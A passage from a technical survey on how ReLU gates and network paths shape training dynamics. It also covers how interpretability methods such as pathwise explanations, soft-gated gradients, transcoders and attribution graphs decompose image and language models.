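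The step size explains part of the difference between the two studies. Wang and Ma assume infinitely small steps, under which $b$ in the three-point example would settle at zero instead of jumping back and forth across it. The three-point and MNIST runs use steps of constant size and continue long after the network fits the data.

Both studies are compatible with the measurements of Pérez-Corral and colleagues, who averaged over all gates in much larger networks and stopped training when the validation score no longer improved. Their rescaled curves could also hide a constant background of flips. But the late changes are a reason to be cautious about freezing gates as soon as the flip rate drops. The flips in the three-point example could safely be ignored, but those that Wang and Ma describe change which units respond to each class.

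### How fast a network learns under given gates

If we know the gates in advance, we can sometimes calculate the entire course of training. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, introduced gated deep linear networks for this purpose. These networks consist of linear modules, each a layer of weights, and gates that switch modules on or off for each example. A pathway is a chain of modules from input to output. Unlike a path in the neural path kernel, it contains whole layers instead of single units.

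Each pathway learns only from the examples for which it is open. Take a pathway with two layers and a single output, and average the product of label and input over the dataset, counting only those examples. Let $s$ be the length of the resulting vector, and let $d$ be the average squared input along its direction, again counting only those examples. Under assumptions set out below, the strength $a$ of the pathway follows

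$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - d\,a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. From a small start, $a$ grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$ and levels off at $s/d$. The learning time is therefore roughly proportional to $1/s$.

Saxe and colleagues describe training as a race between pathways. A module that belongs to several pathways learns faster because it receives updates from all of them, and this biases these networks towards shared representations.

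The equation assumes that each layer's weights have lined up with the directions in which inputs and labels correlate, and that the inputs vary most along those same directions. The first condition typically holds in networks that start from small weights and learn features.

*Make Haste Slowly* applies this theory to ReLU networks through a task with four examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| $(-1,-1,-\Delta)$ | $-1$ |
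| $(1,-1,\Delta)$ | $1$ |
| $(-1,1,\Delta)$ | $1$ |
| $(1,1,-\Delta)$ | $-1$ |

The first two coordinates form the XOR problem, in which the label depends on whether the coordinates differ, so no flat boundary in those two coordinates separates the classes. The sign of the third coordinate also gives the label, but this signal is weak when $\Delta$ is small.

One candidate gated network has two pathways, one open for both positive examples and the other for both negative ones. For the positive pathway, the first two coordinates cancel and the third adds up:

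$$\tfrac14\big[(1,-1,\Delta) + (-1,1,\Delta)\big] = \big(0,\,0,\,\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big), \qquad s_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

The other candidate has four pathways, each open for a single example. Nothing cancels, but each pathway learns from only a quarter of the data:

$$s_{\text{XOR}} = \tfrac14\sqrt{1+1+\Delta^2} = \tfrac14\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}.$$

The two networks learn equally fast when $\Delta/2 = \tfrac14\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$, which gives $4\Delta^2 = 2+\Delta^2$ and so $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. At $\Delta = 0.5$, $s$ is 0.25 for the two-pathway network and 0.375 for the four-pathway network, so the four-pathway network learns about 1.5 times as fast. At $\Delta = 2$, $s$ is 1 and 0.61 respectively, so the two-pathway network learns faster.

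ReLU units can produce both kinds of gate. A unit whose weights point along the third coordinate is on for exactly the two positive examples. A unit whose weights point towards one example is on only for that example if $\Delta$ is below $\sqrt2$.

In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units and very small initial weights closely followed the calculated loss curve of whichever of the two gated networks learned faster, for every value of $\Delta$ shown. Training therefore produces the gates under which the values learn fastest. For $\Delta$ between 0 and about 0.82, those gates give the ReLU network a nonlinear boundary, even though a flat one would separate the classes.

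The same paper studies a larger task, in which the network receives an object and one of three contexts and has to list the object's properties. Some properties are the same in every context, and others depend on the context. The gated network that matches the ReLU network has four pathways. One is open in all contexts, and each of the other three is open in two contexts. A pathway that is open in two contexts learns from more examples than one that is open in a single context would. It also makes errors, which the other pathways learn to cancel.

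*Make Haste Slowly* finds such pathways without guessing by recording, at intervals during training, which examples open each hidden unit, then grouping units with similar records. On the three-context task, four groups reproduced the four pathways. The method works only if each unit's gates stay much the same during training, and both worked examples assume gates fixed from the start. That assumption would not hold for Wang and Ma's network, where whole groups of units change their gates after the network has fitted the data.

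## Gates and paths in explanations of trained models

When a ReLU classifier labels a photograph as a fox, its collapsed affine map gives the exact response of the fox score to a small change in any pixel. But a heat map of these responses over the photograph often looks like noise, so some researchers have used the gates and paths behind the affine map to get clearer explanations. Others have applied similar decompositions to language models, most of which don't contain ReLUs.

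### Keeping only some of the active paths

In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) hold the gates at their values for the given image and choose a subset of the hidden units. They then add the values of the paths that run only through chosen units. This gives an affine map like the collapsed one, but with fewer terms.

The selection starts at the last hidden layer and works downwards. At each layer, the method computes how much each unit contributes to the score of every class through the units already chosen above it. It converts each unit's contributions into shares that sum to 1 over the classes. Among the units whose share for the class in question is larger than 1 divided by the number of classes, it keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a preset number. The selection stops after a preset number of layers, and the ordinary collapsed map covers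 the layers below.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network:

$$h_1 = -x_1 + x_2, \quad h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 4, \quad k = h_1^+ - h_2^+ + 2, \quad y = k^+ - 1.$$

At the input $(1,4)$, all three gates are on and $y = 3$, which indicates the positive class because the output is positive. The collapsed map is $-2x_1 + 5$, which does not depend on $x_2$. The method discards $h_2$ because it lowers the output. The remaining path contributes $-x_1 + x_2$, which suggests that $x_2$ supports the positive class. Lim and colleagues consider this explanation more consistent because the discarded path supports the opposite class.

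Which explanation is better depends on how much the input changes. If $x_2$ moves slightly, the output stays at 3, as the collapsed map predicts. If we set $x_2$ to zero, both first-layer gates close and the output falls to 1. The collapsed map predicts no change here, while the chosen path predicts a fall of 4, which is in the right direction but twice the actual fall.

Lim and colleagues tested the method with large changes of this kind. In the insertion test, they add pixels to a blank image in order of supposed importance, and a good explanation raises the class score early. In the deletion test, they remove pixels from the original image in the same order, and a good explanation lowers the score early. The table gives the average score over each test. The last column in each half shows the best of four other standard methods.

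| Network | Insertion (higher is better): chosen paths | Collapsed map | Best other | Deletion (lower is better): chosen paths | Collapsed map | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.928 | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.148 |

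The chosen paths do best on every insertion test but on none of the deletion tests, and on CIFAR-10 deletion they do much worse than the collapsed map. The insertion test may suit the method particularly well, because it rewards finding pixels that support a class, and the method keeps only units that support one. The scores also vary with the number of layers and units, which the user has to choose.

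The subsets seem to depend on the class. For most classes, the method picked some units for nearly every image and others for almost none, and it picked quite different units for huskies and red foxes. Starting from a single unit in the last layer sometimes isolated a part of the image, such as a fox's eyes or ears. These are selected examples, so we don't know how often this works.

### Softening the gates in the backward pass

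Instead of discarding paths, one can give partial weight to those that are nearly active. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, runs the network normally, so its prediction doesn't change, and replaces the hard gates with soft ones only when computing the gradient. Without biases, the result for input coordinate $i$ is

$$\sum_{p:\, s(p) = i} v_p \prod_{j \in p} \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_j(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

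where $z_j(x)$ is the ordinary pre-activation of hidden unit $j$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ sets the softness. With hard gates, this sum is the entry of the collapsed map.

In the eight-path network, the gate of $b_2$ closes at $(3,1)$ on the way from $A$ to $B$. With $\tau = 0.3$, the two gradients on either side are:

| Input | Pre-activation of $b_2$ | Hard gates | Soft gates |
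|---|---|---|---|
| $(2.9, 1)$ | $0.1$ | $(3, -3)$ | $(2.58, -1.74)$ |
| $(3.1, 1)$ | $-0.1$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(2.42, -1.25)$ |

The soft gradient changes gradually, but it doesn't give the exact response. At $(3.1, 1)$ the output doesn't depend on $x_2$, yet the soft gradient's $x_2$ component is $-1.25$. The soft gradient is closer to an average over nearby regions.

The 2025 experiments were mainly visual. Satkiewicz moved images a few steps along the soft gradient of a class in ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, all trained on ImageNet. Recognisable features of that class appeared, while ordinary gradients produced barely discernible ones. The same $\tau$ worked for all three networks, although similar quality was harder to get with newer ResNet-50 weights.

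A later revision, which calls the method semantic pullbacks, adds a comparison of four kinds of gradient explanation with their soft-gated versions, using five measures on each of three ImageNet models. Soft gates did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive.

The gains were largest for convolutional networks. On VGG-11, softening the plain gradient reduced the error in predicting how the score changes when patches are replaced from 100 to 16. The explanation's relative change under tiny changes to the image fell from 0.90 to 0.21. On a vision transformer, the prediction error fell only from 8.9 to 6.3, and the explanation's relative change rose slightly. The transformer may have gained less because its hidden units already have smooth gates.

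For these two models, soft gates improved most measures, but seven of the 40 averages got worse. Five of those seven were for the same measure, which tests whether the score changes more when pixels with higher attributions are replaced.

### An implicit linear model?

For fixed gates, a ReLU network's output is linear in the path values, but the gates change during training. To explain why soft gates help, Satkiewicz hypothesizes that a fixed rule for selecting paths emerges early and that the actual gates follow it with some noise. From then on, training would resemble kernel regression with fixed path features. The soft gradient would look clearer because soft gates approximate the fixed rule better than hard gates do.

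The hypothesis allows the rule to select any set of paths for an input, but actual gates can't do this because each gate belongs to a unit that many paths share. If the paths through $a_1, b_1$ and through $a_2, b_2$ are active, all four gates are on, so the paths through $a_1, b_2$ and $a_2, b_1$ are active too. The hypothesis therefore attributes to the network a model that its gates can only approximate.

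In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that "linear" was misleading, since linear models can't do what deep networks do. Satkiewicz replied that the model is linear in its path features, not in the pixels, like any other kernel method. Another reader pointed out that the network is only locally linear and that the nonlinearity is much of what makes it interesting. The path formula supports this objection, because it can move any nonlinear behaviour into the gates without explaining it.

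A reader also warned that heat maps have misled researchers before, so attractive images are weak evidence. Satkiewicz answered that the hypothesis gives a reason to trust the images. But the 2025 paper uses the images as evidence for the hypothesis, which makes the argument circular. The later measurements don't depend on how the images look, so they are a better response to the warning. They still test only the explanations, not whether a fixed rule exists.

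Testing the hypothesis would require tracking the gates through training, but these experiments used finished networks. The available evidence is mixed. Pérez-Corral and colleagues found that gates often settle before weights do, but in Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiment, gates kept becoming more useful long after epoch 10. If a fixed rule existed by epoch 10, the gates must still have matched it poorly. The revised paper leaves a systematic investigation to future work.

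### Fixed and input-dependent terms in language models

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a running vector for each one. Each layer adds to these vectors the outputs of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which here has one hidden layer and processes each token separately. A hidden unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so a path through it can be hard to interpret.

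Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a transcoder. This is a much wider ReLU network with one hidden layer, which they train to reproduce the MLP's output with few hidden units active at a time. They call these units features. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines its activation, and a decoder vector $d_i$:

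$$z_i(x) = \max(0,\, e_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

The feature adds $z_i(x)\,d_i$ to the running vector. A feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the running vector with $e_j$, so the direct contribution of $i$ to its pre-activation is

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\ \underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}} .$$

If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2, and an inactive feature contributes nothing. The original MLP has no such fixed number, because the effect of one direction on another depends on the state of all the hidden units in between.

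The fixed term corresponds to a weight on a path, but the input-dependent term is more than a gate. It also contains the size of the activation, which sums up everything that reached the feature from earlier layers. The gates appear when we follow a chain further. The contribution of $i$ to a third feature $k$ by way of $j$ is

$$z_i(x)\; g_j(x)\; (d_i\cdot e_j)(d_j\cdot e_k),$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the gate of $j$. Expanding $z_i(x)$ in the same way separates all gates from all fixed terms, as in a ReLU network. The main difference is that these are paths through the transcoder, which only approximates the model.

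Dunefsky and colleagues used the fixed terms to infer what features do without reading the text that activates them. In one case, they began with a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, kept the largest contributions to it, and repeated the step for each contributing feature. The fixed terms then showed that the earliest features respond to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. From this, they guessed that the original feature responds to semicolons between citations, and they confirmed the guess by reading the text that activates it.

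They also studied how the model completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. When they kept fewer than 24 units in one layer, the most variable transcoder features preserved more of this ability than the same number of original hidden units. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same split for models of single-cell data.

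### Active connections for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) map the active features for a single prompt and the connections between them. In their transcoders, a feature can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values for that prompt, and add error terms so that the output matches the original model's exactly. Only the features' activation functions remain nonlinear.

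In the resulting attribution graph, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ sums over every linear route from $s$ to $t$, whether directly along the running vector or through attention blocks. Apart from a constant, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. An edge is therefore already a sum of many paths, and part of its weight depends on the prompt because the frozen attention weights do.

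An 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main routes, each running from one of the last three words of the name, through features for that word's first letter, to the output. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a word's features in the original model, the features for its first letter weakened.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so they remove the less influential parts. They replace every edge by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another over paths of all lengths is the corresponding entry of

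$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

This gives the sum over all paths without listing them. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

The graphs match the model only approximately. When the largest transcoder replaced all MLPs in the 18-layer model, with no error terms, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude very easy ones. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. One layer after a change to a feature, the graph's model and the original responded in similar directions, but the differences grew over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention.

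They also tried using only the fixed weights, without prompts. Many of the largest weights made no sense, because they connected features that are never active together. Path values in a ReLU network have the same problem, since a path can have a large value but never be active. When they weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together, many more of the top connections were interpretable.

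Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, describe on Neuronpedia how they have replicated and extended this work. Anthropic has released tools for applying it to open-weight models.

### One linear map for a whole language model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, goes back to a single collapsed map and leaves the original model as it is. Many language models use smooth gates, such as in the Swish unit $z\,\sigma(z)$. If we hold $\sigma(z)$ at its value for the prompt, the unit just multiplies its pre-activation by a constant. In the common SwiGLU layer, which multiplies a Swish output by a second linear function of the input, Golden freezes the entire Swish factor. Freezing the attention weights and the normalisation factors removes the remaining nonlinearity. The model's output vector, from which it predicts the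 next token, is then

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for the input vector $x_i$ of each token.

Golden checked this on models with up to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The relative error was about one in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic, which is about what rounding would produce.

But this exactness holds only for the given prompt. In a ReLU network, the collapsed map also gives the correct slope, because hard gates stay constant when the input changes slightly. Smooth gates change with the input, so freezing them generally gives the wrong slope. For Swish at $z = 1$, the output is 0.73 and the frozen gate gives a slope of 0.73, but the true slope is 0.93. Golden notes that the map would be very different a short distance from the original input.

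The linear map isn't unique either, because it depends on which factors are frozen. Suppose a SwiGLU unit has $w\cdot x = 2$ and $u\cdot x = 3$, so its output is $2\,\sigma(2)\cdot 3 = 5.28$. Freezing the Swish factor gives the linear function $1.76\,u\cdot x$, while freezing $\sigma(2)$ and $u\cdot x$ gives $2.64\,w\cdot x$. Both are exact at this input, but the first attributes the output to $u$ and the second to $w$. In a ReLU network, the behaviour across the linear region rules out such alternatives.

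Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and that many of these directions correspond to tokens related to the prompt or the prediction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the tokens included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In three pilot examples, adding the matrix from a prompt about the Golden Gate to the computation for another prompt made the model mention the bridge. This suggests that the matrix contains information about the topic, but three examples are too few to show how reliably it transfers.

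### Difficulties in explaining by paths

A large network has too many paths to inspect one by one, so the methods above all combine them by unit, by feature or in a single matrix. Each combination can hide cancellation, as in the eight-path network. Choosing the largest contributions doesn't solve this. Suppose a feature receives contributions of 10, $-9$ and 1, so its pre-activation is 2. The contribution of 1 is only 5% of the total absolute value, but removing it halves the pre-activation.

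Interventions can test a choice of paths, but they also change gates that the explanation holds fixed. One can prevent this by freezing those gates during the test, as Ameisen and colleagues do with attention weights. The test then makes the same assumptions as the explanation, so it can miss effects that work through the frozen parts. In the acronym example, the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

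For the features themselves, attribution graphs do go some way towards explaining gates. The edges into an active feature show what pushed it over its threshold. The linear form of the pre-activation also limits which gates are possible. Suppose a feature receives separate contributions from the two numbers in an addition, and is meant to be active whenever they sum to 5. Its pre-activations satisfy

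$$z(1,4) + z(2,3) = z(1,3) + z(2,4).$$

With a threshold of zero, if the feature is active for $1+4$ and $2+3$, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for $1+3$ or $2+4$, which have the wrong sums. The model therefore needs intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

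Closed gates are harder to explain. An attribution graph contains only active features, so if one feature keeps another switched off, the graph omits both the second feature and the connection between them. The path sum has the same gap, because an inactive path contributes zero whether its gate was far below or just below the threshold.
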